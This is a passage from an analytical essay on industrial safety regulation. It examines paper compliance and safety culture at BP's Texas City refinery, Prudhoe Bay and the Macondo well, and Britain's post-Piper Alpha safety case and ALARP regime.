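The CSB interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents in its investigation of the explosion. It also examined a company's safety culture for the first time. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007), its summary, attributed the disaster to BP as a whole, from the refinery to the executives in London. The CSB found that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest had steadily weakened the plant.

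The CSB had also urged BP in August 2005 to convene an outside panel. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. Its 11 members included a retired admiral who had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. BP paid for the panel, but the CSB judged its work thorough and independent. The panel examined safety culture, management systems and corporate oversight at all five of BP's US refineries, but BP did not ask it to find the cause of the explosion.

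The Baker Panel concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at all five of its US refineries. The Department of Energy (2007), which sent its contractors a summary of the findings, noted that BP's internal auditors had looked mainly at compliance and legal questions. They rarely compared the refineries with best practice elsewhere or asked how safely the plants ran. Reports from individual refineries also lost detail as staff combined them on the way up to executives. For example, according to the CSB, BP's refining division told the chief executive that it had made "real advancements" in safety in 2004 but did not mention the three deaths at Texas City that year.

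Izundu reported that the panel could not determine whether cost-cutting had caused the weaknesses in BP's culture. BP's chief executive, John Browne, denied that it had. The CSB's evidence on this point is stronger because it includes BP's own analyses from before the explosion, which were not written to explain it. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, responded to the panel's findings by pointing out that refineries had a much lower injury rate than American manufacturing as a whole, although the panel had just explained why injury rates were the wrong measure.

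OSHA had made a similar mistake. It chose sites to inspect largely by their injury rates, so it was unlikely to inspect a refinery with few injuries. In the 20 years before the explosion, ten workers died at Texas City, but OSHA carried out only one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998. After negotiations, it collected $77,860 in fines over those years.

### Which rules BP broke

The evidence from Texas City largely contradicts the idea that BP satisfied its regulators while its plant decayed. After the explosion, OSHA cited BP for 301 egregious and willful violations and fined it $21 million, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. Federal rules dating from 1992 required a study of whether the tower's relief system could cope with an emergency, and BP could produce no evidence that anyone had done one. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said that existing rules "would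 likely have prevented the tragedy" if BP had followed them.

The Texas City refinery also had paper compliance. Its maintenance system let staff close work orders for repairs that no one had made. In 2001 BP's head office issued a standard on preventing catastrophic releases, and the refinery decided that its existing program covered everything in it. The CSB described a "check the box" habit, in which staff marked safety steps as complete when they were not. False entries like these also break the rules, so some failures at Texas City count as both paper compliance and violations.

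The rules had gaps as well. Nothing required BP to assess how a budget cut or a merger would affect safety, and the CSB asked OSHA to add such a requirement. No widely accepted standard limited refinery operators' hours. The exemption from federal air rules also helped BP keep its old vent system. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards.

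Cases in which BP followed a rule in substance and harm still occurred are harder to find. In September 2004 hot water and steam burned three workers as they opened a pipe, and two of them died. The refinery's head said they had followed the established procedure for isolating the equipment and had broken no work rule. OSHA attributes two deaths before the explosion, apparently the same two, to a breakdown in the refinery's system for isolating equipment. If both accounts are right, the workers followed an inadequate procedure, much as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

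### The Prudhoe Bay leak

In March 2006, a year after the explosion at Texas City, BP's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska leaked 212,252 gallons of oil onto the tundra. It was the largest spill recorded on the North Slope, the oil region along Alaska's Arctic coast. Investigators found that BP had maintained and inspected the corroded pipes poorly. The leak may have gone on for up to five days before anyone noticed. BP paid more than $20 million in fines and restitution.

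Federal pipeline safety rules at the time exempted low-pressure oil lines in rural areas, including this one. BP could face penalties after the spill, but the rules had not required it to send inspection devices through the pipe to look for corrosion, the inspection most likely to have prevented the spill. BP was free to decide how often to inspect the inside of the line, and it did so too rarely.

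Injury statistics would not have revealed the danger, because a pipe wall can corrode away without hurting anyone. BP counted oil spills, but the CSB notes that BP classed them as an environmental measure. In its *Sustainability Review 2009*, BP reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. A fall in the number of spills would reveal little about the risk of a very large one.

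### Progress on schedule

The Baker Panel made ten recommendations, and BP agreed to carry out all of them. One was to appoint an independent expert to check on the rest, and BP chose L. Duane Wilson, a panel member (BP, 2007). In his third annual report, covering 2009, Wilson wrote that BP had met "virtually all" of that year's refinery milestones on schedule. The Deepwater Horizon exploded less than four months after the end of 2009.

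Wilson's finding is less flattering to BP than it seems, because the milestones came from plans that its own refining division had drawn up. He added that BP had developed most of the new systems and standards it needed, but that the refineries still had much work to do to put them fully into practice. Meeting such a milestone shows that a company has written a standard or set up a system by a certain date, but not whether its operators will act differently.

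OSHA inspected Texas City from May to October 2009 and judged it much more harshly. OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* lists proposed penalties of $87.43 million, four times the fine for the explosion. Of this, $56.7 million was for 270 alleged failures to do what BP had promised in its 2005 settlement. The remaining $30.73 million was for 439 new violations that OSHA classed as willful, 411 of which concerned pressure-relief devices, a type of equipment that BP had never properly studied before the explosion.

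Wilson and the OSHA inspectors could both have been right, because he was measuring progress against BP's plans at five refineries while they were checking one refinery's compliance with the law and a signed agreement. BP disputed the citations. In August 2010 it settled the 270 that concerned the earlier agreement, but not the other 439. BP says that it had met all its commitments under the new settlement by March 2012, and that outside experts checked the work.

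Four more workers died at the refinery between 2005 and the 2009 inspection. One died when the top blew off a pressure vessel. The other three died in personal safety accidents involving a lift, a light circuit and a front-end loader. BP had cut its overall injury rate, but Texas City was still dangerous for individual workers.

BP also made real changes. It promised to eliminate vents like the one at Texas City and to move trailers away from hazardous units. It created a central division to set safety standards and audit the company's operations, and it planned to spend $1.7 billion a year on its US refineries from 2007 to 2010, up from $1.2 billion in 2005. The Baker Panel had already thought safety culture at Texas City was improving, and Wilson reported significant progress every year. But the work was slow. In October 2009 John Bresland, then the CSB's chairman, wrote in *CSB Statement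 Following OSHA BP Citations* that all ten recommendations from the agency's 2007 report were still open. The CSB did not close its recommendation to BP's board until May 2016. By then, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2016), the board had added several directors with experience of overseeing process safety.

BP's drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico was reportedly excellent until 2010, which is the best argument that its refineries were not typical of the whole company. Wilson's reviews covered only refining, so they are not evidence either way about the rigs. But if an excellent record meant few injuries and no blowouts, Texas City's managers had the same kind of evidence before the refinery explosion in March 2005.

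## Paper compliance: the Macondo permits and the Gulf oil spill response plans

BP measured safety on its Gulf wells much as it had at Texas City. Safety was the top 2009 performance target for John Guide, who ran BP's operations at the Macondo well, and BP scored it by counting recordable injuries. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), BP did not track whether its drilling staff's decisions raised the risk of a blowout. It did track time and money closely. The Deepwater Horizon cost BP about $533,000 a day, and by April 20, 2010, the well was at least 38 days late and had cost more than $142 million, against a planned $96 million.

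BP needed approval from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, for its well design and every later change to it. BP filed more than ten applications, which record what it told the agency about sealing the well. Investigators later asked the agency's staff what they had checked.

### Cementing the bottom of the well

Drillers hold oil and gas down with mud, a dense fluid that fills the well and presses on the rock. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the commission's main report, explains that the mud's weight must stay within a range that can be narrow. Mud that is too light lets oil and gas enter the well, which drillers call a kick, and mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and drains away. On April 9 the mud at Macondo cracked the rock 18,193 feet below sea level. The crew plugged the cracks, but BP's engineers gave up on their target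 of 20,200 feet and stopped at 18,360. They had already found at least 50 million barrels of oil and gas, so they decided to seal the well and have another rig prepare it for production later.

To seal the bottom of the well, the crew lowers a steel pipe called casing into the hole and pumps cement down through it. The cement rises into the gap between the steel and the rock, where it sets. The fragile rock could not take much pressure, so BP used a small volume of cement, which Halliburton lightened with gas bubbles. Devices called centralizers hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that the cement spreads evenly around it. BP's original design called for at least 16, but its supplier had only six of the type BP preferred. A Halliburton engineer calculated that six would not be enough to keep channels of mud out of the cement. BP's engineering team leader had 15 more of a different type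 flown to the rig, but Guide objected that parts might come off and that they would take ten hours to install. BP used six, and one of its engineers wrote that the team would "probably be fine".

Federal rules set few requirements for the cement. An operator had to state its type and amount, and the cement had to control the pressure in the rock and reach at least 500 feet above the highest oil or gas. No rule covered centralizers or foamed cement, or required BP to test the cement in a laboratory and report the results. MMS staff told the chief counsel's team that the 500-foot rule was the only one they routinely enforced. But BP's applications did not give the depth of the highest oil or gas, so a reviewer could hardly have checked compliance with that rule.

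On April 14 and 15, BP filed three applications covering the final casing. In the first, it described the pipe as 7 inches wide on one page and 9 inches on another. In the second, it left out a section of steel lining that was already in the well. In all three, it gave the volume of cement as 150 cubic feet, or about 26 barrels, which would have fallen far short of the 500-foot mark. It actually planned to pump 60 barrels. MMS approved all three. The mistakes did no harm, but the approvals suggest that the agency's reviewer was not reading closely.

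Federal rules required further checks only if the crew saw signs of a bad cement job. The rig's gauges showed none, but they reveal little about whether cement has sealed. BP decided not to survey the cement with instruments. Its own engineering standards required a formal risk assessment of the cement, but nobody on the team seems to have brought this up, so BP apparently broke its own rule while meeting the government's. The cement did not seal the well, which the Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* called the central cause of the blowout.

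### The plug and the pressure test

Before a rig leaves an unfinished well, its crew adds a second barrier in case the cement at the bottom leaks. Federal rules required a plug in the casing with its top no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. On April 16 BP asked permission to put the top of its plug at 3,000 feet because it wanted the Deepwater Horizon to fit a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the casing in place once a well is producing oil. Operators normally fit the sleeve later, but BP's staff estimated that doing it early would save five and a half days of rig time and more than $2 million. Fitting the sleeve took 100,000 pounds of force, which BP planned to supply by hanging about 3,000 feet of pipe underneath, so the plug had to sit below the pipe.

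BP explained its request in 40 words, and MMS approved it in less than 90 minutes. The regulations allowed an exception only if the alternative was at least as safe as the normal method. The official who granted the exception spoke to BP first and thought it was a good idea to fit the sleeve early, but he admitted he had no training in the procedure. Nobody at the agency considered how the plan would affect the pressure in the well.

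BP wanted the plug to set in seawater, so the crew would first have to replace all the mud above 8,367 feet with seawater. Fluid exerts 0.052 pounds per square inch per foot of depth for each pound per gallon of density. The mud weighed 14.0 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs about 8.6, so the change would cut the pressure at the bottom of the well by 0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 8,367, or about 2,350 pounds per square inch. The oil and gas would then push up harder than the fluid pressed down, leaving the cement at the bottom as the only barrier in the well. If the plug had been 2,000 feet higher, as the rule required, the pressure loss would have been about a quarter smaller. BP added to the risk by removing the mud before setting the plug.

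The crew therefore needed to know whether the cement had sealed, which a negative-pressure test could show. In this test, a crew replaces some of the heavy mud with lighter fluid, releases the remaining pressure, closes the well and watches it. The cement is holding if the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, but if the pressure climbs again, something is leaking in. The companies and outside experts all agreed afterward that a well like Macondo needs this test, but no federal rule required it or described how to do it. BP had told MMS in its April 16 application that it would carry one out.

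BP's engineers went through at least four versions of the procedure in nine days. The first draft, on April 12, left out the negative-pressure test until one of BP's well site leaders, its supervisors on the rig, reminded the engineer who wrote it. BSEE's *Negative Test Protocols* lists two further notes from the same engineer on April 20, the day of the blowout, and the crew first saw the new procedure at 11 that morning. It called for them to test the well halfway through replacing the mud, but BP seems to have told MMS that they would test it beforehand. BP did not report the change, although it had asked for approval of a similar one in 2006. Its staff later said that the new test was stricter. BP's application was so vague that people still disagree about whether the crew broke the application's terms.

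During the test, the crew could not keep the drill pipe pressure at zero, and it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. An experienced Transocean supervisor blamed a "bladder effect", saying that heavy mud pressing on a closed rubber valve was raising the pressure below it. Investigators have found nobody else who thinks this effect exists. BP's well site leaders accepted the explanation and declared the test a success. They did not consult two senior BP drilling managers who were visiting the rig, and no BP policy required them to consult anyone. One of these managers later saw the explanation in an email and replied with several hundred question marks.

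### Replacing the mud, and the blowout preventer

The crew kept replacing mud with seawater, and oil and gas began to flow into the well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council concluded that the companies had proceeded although nobody had shown that the cement was sound. Federal rules required the crew to watch the well continuously and to use the "best available and safest" technology. But the rig's most sophisticated instruments for detecting a kick were part of the drilling equipment, which was no longer in the well, and MMS did not require a substitute. The crew missed several signs of trouble in the last hour.

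By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, gas had already passed it and was rising toward the rig, and the device failed to seal the well. Unlike the pressure test, the blowout preventer was subject to detailed federal rules, and the companies appear to have broken one of them. The regulations relied on an American Petroleum Institute standard that required companies to take a blowout preventer apart and inspect it every three to five years. The main sections of this one were last certified in December 2000. BP's own auditors noticed in September 2009 that some parts were overdue for inspection. An MMS inspector visited the rig on April 1, 2010, and did not mention the overdue inspection, perhaps because it was not on the agency's checklist. It is uncertain whether a timely inspection would have made the device work.

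MMS had also let BP test parts of the blowout preventer at lower pressures than the rules specified, a common practice in the industry. But the agency sometimes refused requests. On March 10 it rejected BP's request to postpone a scheduled test, which shows that its staff could be firm when they had a clear rule to apply.

### The spill response plans

BP also had to file a plan for cleaning up a large spill. Its plan for the Gulf, dated June 30, 2009, was 582 pages long, and its plan for the Deepwater Horizon's site added 52 more. MMS had approved both before BP drilled the well. After the blowout, the Associated Press reviewed the plans and found that BP had greatly exaggerated its readiness, as reported in CBS News' *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate*. BP had listed Peter Lutz, a professor who died in 2005, as a wildlife expert to call. Several other experts' names and telephone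 numbers were wrong, and the numbers for two offices that help stranded marine mammals no longer worked. BP's list of sensitive local wildlife included walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals, none of which live near the Gulf.

Mistakes like these are embarrassing but would not have let much oil escape. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, points out a more serious omission. BP had included nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout. For a leak that the crew could not stop, BP said only that it would activate the plan and "assemble a team of technical experts".

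Three other companies, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips, had used almost the same words. In June 2010 a House subcommittee compared their Gulf plans with those of BP and Shell, and the hearing transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2013), records its findings. The same contractor, The Response Group, had written all five plans. The subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, said their contents were 90 percent identical. Four of the plans covered the protection of walruses, and three listed Lutz. ExxonMobil's plan had 40 pages on dealing with the press, including 13 drafted press releases, but only nine on removing oil. *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place To Deal With a Spill* (Mufson and Eilperin, 2010) reports that the companies had filed these plans to get drilling permits and that MMS had approved every one.

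ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, answered that the plans looked alike because the companies shared the same boats, booms and skimmers. That is a reasonable defense of the equipment lists, but it doesn't explain why the plans mentioned walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. It also means that five companies were counting the same equipment in their plans. For example, BP's plan and the other companies' plans all relied on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, stored in one Mississippi town. Two large spills at once would have left one company without it.

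BP said in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. Chevron and Shell each claimed more than 200,000, and ExxonMobil more than 150,000. The actual leak was much smaller. Government scientists later estimated that about 4.9 million barrels came out of the well over 87 days, or about 56,000 a day. They estimated that skimmers collected about 3 percent of the oil, or roughly 150,000 barrels, which is less than BP had claimed it could handle in a single day. Crews burned another 5 percent or so on the surface. Ships took in about 810,000 barrels directly from the well, but mostly through equipment that BP's engineers put together during the emergency. Together, the three methods recovered or destroyed about a quarter of the oil.

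The comparison is a little unfair to BP, because companies calculate these capacities from equipment ratings, and skimmers do worse on the open sea. Lamar McKay, the president of BP America, told the subcommittee that the response on the water had been "pretty effective" and that BP's plans had been its foundation. But the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill* concludes that, although the national system had coped well with about 1,500 spills a year, companies and agencies had not planned adequately for an uncontrolled leak from an offshore well.

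### What a careful reader could have caught

A reviewer who knew no engineering could have questioned the mention of walruses and found out about Lutz by calling his university. Anyone who compared two companies' plans would have seen that they were nearly the same. It would have taken a petroleum engineer to ask how BP meant to stop a leak a mile underwater. An engineer could also have noticed that 26 barrels of cement were too few, or asked what would hold back the oil while the crew replaced the mud. But nobody at MMS could have known about Halliburton's failed laboratory tests of the cement or the last changes to the pressure test, because the companies did not report them.

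MMS had few people to do this reading. The New Orleans office handled at least a quarter of all Gulf drilling permits, and one engineer there reviewed several hundred a year, or more than one every working day. BP kept changing its plans, which left him even less time.

The staff also defined their job narrowly. Some officials who reviewed Macondo noticed risks in BP's design, or safer features that it had left out, but did not tell BP. They explained that their role was to check whether a design met the regulations. One feared being held responsible if he recommended a design that caused problems. The staff rarely questioned BP's predictions about the rock and could not recall ever rejecting an application over one. The Kemeny Commission had found the same narrow focus on compliance among nuclear regulators in 1979. It was just as strong at MMS, even though the agency had far fewer rules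 to check.

The agency's revenue role probably did harm less directly. MMS raised money for the government by leasing the seabed, and more deepwater drilling brought in more money. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that this role conflicted with the agency's duty to keep drilling safe, and that MMS lacked the money and trained petroleum engineers to oversee deepwater wells. An earlier inquiry found that some employees in the agency's royalty program had affairs with oil company officials, but the chief counsel's team found no evidence that unethical conduct played any part in the blowout. The Macondo permits look more like the work of an overloaded official with a short checklist than of one trying to please BP.

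The Interior Department had also exempted many offshore operations from describing a possible blowout in their filings, through a 2003 policy and a 2008 notice. According to the Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill*, the department reversed this on June 18, 2010, when it began to require companies to explain how they would prevent a blowout. New rules also required operators to conduct the negative-pressure test and file their procedures and criteria for it. The rules still did not specify how to interpret the results, which the Macondo crew had misinterpreted.

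### Gross negligence or human error

In September 2014 Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, ruled that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct. He found that BP had made a series of risky decisions, mainly to save time and money, and that together they showed a conscious disregard of known dangers. He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, and found the two contractors negligent but not grossly negligent. The ruling raised the maximum federal penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled. The following January he set the amount at 3.19 million barrels, well below the government's estimate, so BP faced a penalty of up to $13.7 billion. Later that year it settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for about $20.8 billion, of which $5.5 billion was the penalty.

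Others saw the blowout as a rare accident. At the House hearing, Fred Upton, the subcommittee's senior Republican, quoted engineers who had advised the interior secretary and blamed "a complex and highly improbable chain of human errors" and several equipment failures. On this view, regulators should correct the particular mistakes, and other companies' wells were not necessarily at risk. Tillerson told the subcommittee that crews deal with kicks routinely, and that a company with a good design, sound equipment and skilled people does not lose control of its well. Two women whose husbands died on the rig had also told Congress that the existing safety rules were sufficient if companies followed them. That is a fair point about the blowout preventer, but no rule covered the pressure test.

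People on the rig made errors, and the worst was to accept the result of the pressure test. But the chain of errors was more likely than the engineers thought. On December 23, 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, passed a well on the same kind of test and then replaced the mud with seawater. The barrier failed and gas entered the pipe leading up to the rig, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean discussed the incident with its North Sea supervisors and posted a warning on an internal website, but there is no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw it.

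The commission went further than Barbier and blamed the industry as well as the three companies. In its view, their failures of risk management "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". *A chain of mistakes*, by Bailey, quotes this passage. Some evidence supports the commission's view, since Halliburton and Transocean worked for many oil companies, and every operator in the Gulf relied on the same thin rules and few reviewers. But investigators studied one well in detail, and they did not show that ExxonMobil or Shell would have accepted that test result. The evidence on spill response is much stronger, because the subcommittee compared five companies' plans and none was ready for a deepwater blowout.

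The chief counsel's team doubted that more regulation of the same kind would help much. They thought that extra inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout, and that regulators who add a rule after every accident will always be behind. In their view, the people at Macondo lacked a sense of personal responsibility for the safety of the well. In an interview after the blowout, one of BP's senior engineers there said he had no idea who was accountable for compliance with the company's own drilling safety standards.

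## Goal-setting regulation and the safety case after Piper Alpha

Britain changed how it regulated offshore oil two decades before the Macondo blowout, after the Piper Alpha accident, which killed 15 times as many people. The old rules were largely prescriptive, requiring operators to use specified equipment or follow specified steps. Most of the new rules are goal-setting. They set the safety result an operator must achieve and leave the operator to show how it will achieve it in a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a particular installation is acceptably safe for a particular use.

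### The night of July 6, 1988

Piper Alpha stood in the North Sea about 110 miles from Aberdeen, with 226 people on board. Pipelines connected it to several other platforms. Two pumps, A and B, moved condensate, a mixture of light liquids such as propane, into the platform's oil export line.

On July 6 pump A was out of service for a repair. Maintenance staff had also removed its pressure safety valve for testing and loosely fitted a metal plate, called a blank flange, over the opening. Each job had its own permit to work, a form that lets everyone on a platform know what work is under way so that one job does not endanger another. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an engineers' organization's summary of the official inquiry, reports that neither permit mentioned the other and that staff had probably filed them in different rooms. The valve job was unfinished when the shift ended,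 so the supervisor suspended its permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators. At the handover the outgoing shift mentioned the pump but not the valve, and neither log recorded the valve work.

Pump B stopped at about 9:45 p.m., according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. The night crew knew only about the repair to pump A, so they started pump A. Condensate escaped through the flange, which was hard to see from the pump and had not been tested for leaks. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kilograms, released over 30 seconds, probably caused the first explosion.

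That explosion cut the main power and put the control room out of action. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual starting because divers were in the water, and the fire now kept everyone away from the controls, so the pumps could not be started. This practice was more cautious about the divers' safety than company policy required, but it protected a few people by removing the automatic fire response for the whole platform. A 1983 audit had recommended ending it. Water might not have helped much anyway, since tests in May had shown that about half the sprinkler heads in the module where the fire was worst were blocked.

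The other platforms kept feeding the fire for 30 to 60 minutes. Their managers knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble but expected to be told if they needed to shut down, and the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications. Shutting down sooner would not have emptied the gas pipelines, which needed several days to lose pressure. The fire weakened these pipelines until they burst, and gas then burned on Piper Alpha as fast as the whole United Kingdom normally used it. About a year earlier, engineers had warned the company in a report that a large gas fire could make evacuation difficult, but managers thought such a fire unlikely.

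Many of the crew went to the accommodation block to await evacuation, as they had been trained to do. Nobody organized an escape, and 81 people died there from smoke. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses or jumped into the sea. The fire killed 165 people on board and two rescuers.

### What Lord Cullen found

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, chaired the public inquiry. It sat for 180 days between November 1988 and February 1990, according to The National Archives' *Piper Alpha Public Inquiry*.

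Piper Alpha's operator, Occidental, had a written procedure for permits. The inquiry found that staff often "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" it. They left out signatures and gas test results. Operations staff often signed off jobs without visiting the site, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them over in person. The lead safety operator monitored the system and reported no problems, so managers assumed there were none.

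The company had reason to know that its permit system was failing. A worker had died in September 1987, partly because of a fault in the system, and the company had pleaded guilty in the resulting case. A senior technician had also raised concerns about permits at a meeting at corporate headquarters earlier in 1988. The company had a procedure to show inspectors, but its staff were not following it, so the failure involved both a broken rule and paper compliance. The men who died in the accommodation block, by contrast, were doing what their training had taught them.

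Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988, a month before the fire. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety", as Vielvoye (1990) reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. He blamed persistent understaffing and poor guidance, but he doubted whether this type of inspection could ever reveal how well a company managed safety.

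Members of Parliament argued about the findings on the day the report came out (Hansard, 1990). Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said the Department of Energy had employed only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, or one for every 27. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, did not dispute this directly, but said the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. He also said Cullen had not questioned how effective the inspections were in their own terms, which is hard to reconcile with Cullen's words about them.

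Wakeham added that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Britain's offshore regulator was thus weak even without the conflict of interest that investigators later found at MMS. Dobson wanted the government to prosecute Occidental, but Scotland's chief law officer decided against it in 1991.

### From prescriptive rules to goals

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. He thought many existing rules had fallen behind technology and imposed solutions where they should have set objectives. As a result, companies might put compliance ahead of wider safety and avoid sound new ideas. The Kemeny Commission had made much the same complaint about American nuclear rules in 1979.

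In 1980 a British committee under J. H. Burgoyne had already recommended goal-setting rules and a single offshore regulator. Dobson accused ministers of doing almost nothing about the recommendations for eight years. Wakeham answered that ministers had followed the committee's majority, who wanted to leave safety with the Department of Energy.

Subsea isolation valves illustrate the change. They close off a pipeline on the seabed, so they could have cut off fuel to the fire on Piper Alpha. The industry expected Cullen to make them compulsory. Instead, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Offshore Installations*, he recommended that each operator show in its safety case that it had made adequate provision against the hazards of its pipelines. One operator might fit the valves while another moved its crew quarters farther from the pipes. The approach works only if someone competent checks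 the second operator's reasoning.

Cullen wanted to keep some prescriptive rules. He specified lifeboats with room for 150 percent of the crew, and smokehoods that protect the wearer for at least ten minutes. Soon after the fire, the government had also ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves near the waterline, without waiting for safety cases. Where engineers agree on the right answer and it fits nearly every platform, a prescriptive rule is quicker to write and easier to enforce.

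The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large plants onshore. Two acts of Parliament followed in 1992 (Barrell, 1992). One gave ministers the legal basis for replacing the old rules with goal-setting ones. The other protected offshore workers from reprisals over safety, after Dobson had complained of sackings and blacklists in the industry.

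According to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, HSE and the industry chose 64 of the first safety cases as early examples, so that each company could learn from HSE's comments before revising its other cases. HSE planned to finish reading the first cases by November 1995.

### What a safety case contains

The current rules are the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. An operator has to show in its safety case that:

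- its management system is adequate to ensure that it obeys the law and manages its contractors satisfactorily
- it has arrangements for audits by someone independent enough of the system to be objective, who may be an employee
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it has assessed how likely each accident is and how bad it would be, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risk.

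The operator of a new production platform must send its case to the regulator at least six months before starting up, and the owner of a mobile drilling rig at least three months before moving it into British waters to work. Neither may begin until the regulator has accepted the case. The regulator is now the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. According to HSE's *Safety Cases*, HSE staff judge each case against published principles. Specialists in subjects such as diving and electrical control review the parts that concern them.

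Acceptance means the regulator finds the operator's argument adequate. It does not transfer responsibility or certify that no accident will happen. If the regulator later concludes the proposed measures are insufficient, the operator must stop. The regulator can also demand revisions and suspend a case if it finds them unacceptable. The installation may not operate during a suspension. Operators must thoroughly review each case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary.

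Another duty addresses the weakness that Cullen found in the permit system. An operator must follow the procedures in its own safety case where they affect safety, and breaking them is a crime. The operator has a defense if following a procedure would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the case. Unlike in most industries, where a company that ignores its own manual breaks only its own rules, offshore inspectors in Britain can enforce detailed procedures that the government never wrote.

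The regulations also require operators to have a policy on preventing major accidents that addresses how they will build and maintain "a strong safety culture". As with the American nuclear regulator's policy statement, an inspector can more easily check that this passage exists than that it is true.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 case about a miner's death, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs somewhat more than its benefit is still compulsory.

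Suppose an operator can spend £2 million on a change that cuts the chance of an accident killing 100 people from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths fall from 0.01 a year (100 × 1/10,000) to 0.001. That averts 0.009 deaths a year, or 0.18 over 20 years, so each death averted costs £2 million ÷ 0.18, or about £11 million.

British officials now value preventing one death at roughly £2 million. This figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, and is not the price of a particular person's life. The £2 million change costs about 5.6 times that value per death prevented, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would reject it. But the gross disproportion test multiplies the value by a factor that favors safety. HSE has never fixed one factor for all cases, though it suggests in its guidance that factors above 10 are seldom needed. It has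 treated 6 as a minimum in its offshore guidance, because one offshore accident can kill so many people. A factor of 6 sets the limit at £12 million per death prevented, so the operator must make the change. The operator would not have to make it at a factor of 3, which regulators have used for ordinary risks to workers and which sets the limit at £6 million.

The answer also depends on risk estimates that nobody can check against experience. If each of the 217 installations in 1988 had run a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the industry would have expected one such accident about every 46 years. An engineer who put the original risk at 1 in 20,000 would calculate that the same change averts only 0.08 deaths, at £25 million per death averted. Either estimate would look reasonable in a safety case.

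The result also depends on the platform's remaining life. With five years left, the change averts 0.045 deaths at about £44 million each, and the operator can reasonably refuse to make it. Under this calculation, operators have the least reason to spend on their oldest platforms, even though these are the most likely to have corroded pipes.

A company's own interest may still justify more spending on safety than ALARP requires. The £2 million change also cuts the chance of losing the platform by 0.0018 over 20 years. If such a loss would cost the company £1 billion, the reduction is worth £1.8 million to it, nearly the whole cost of the change, before counting any lives.

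### Has the North Sea become safer?

Cullen also wanted the regulator to keep a database of oil and gas leaks, which are a better guide to process safety than injuries. HSE's database starts in October 1992. The larger leaks roughly halved between the late 1990s and the late 2000s. British oil production also fell by about half over that decade, but leaks depend more on the number and condition of pipes and joints than on the amount of oil they carry, and many of the pipes were getting older. This suggests that the improvement was real. However, HSE has no comparable figures from before the reform, so it is unclear from the data whether safety cases caused the improvement.

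In the best-known comparison, the National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill reported that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so differences between companies are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This comparison is weaker evidence for the safety case itself. Europe's figures include Norway, which also sets goals but does not require operators to have a safety case accepted. The Gulf had thousands of platforms, many of them small and close to shore, so its workers did a different mix of jobs. The result also depends on which deaths are counted, because one helicopter crash off Scotland in April 2009 killed 16 people. Most important, deaths in a period without a disaster come mainly from falls, lifting and transport, so the figures measure personal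 safety much better than process safety, as they did at BP's refineries. Adding 2010 would have made the American record look worse, and starting in 1988 would have favored the Americans.

Serious failures have continued under the British system. The 2003 gas release described earlier happened on BP's Forties Alpha, a platform that was required to have an accepted safety case. Oberon Houston, a BP engineer who was on board and later resigned, told the National Commission that the company planned to sell the depleted field and spent as little on it as possible, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. He said managers never told anyone to cut corners, but with so much attention to costs "it often ends up like that". Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspectors found safety-critical equipment in poor condition on many North Sea platforms.

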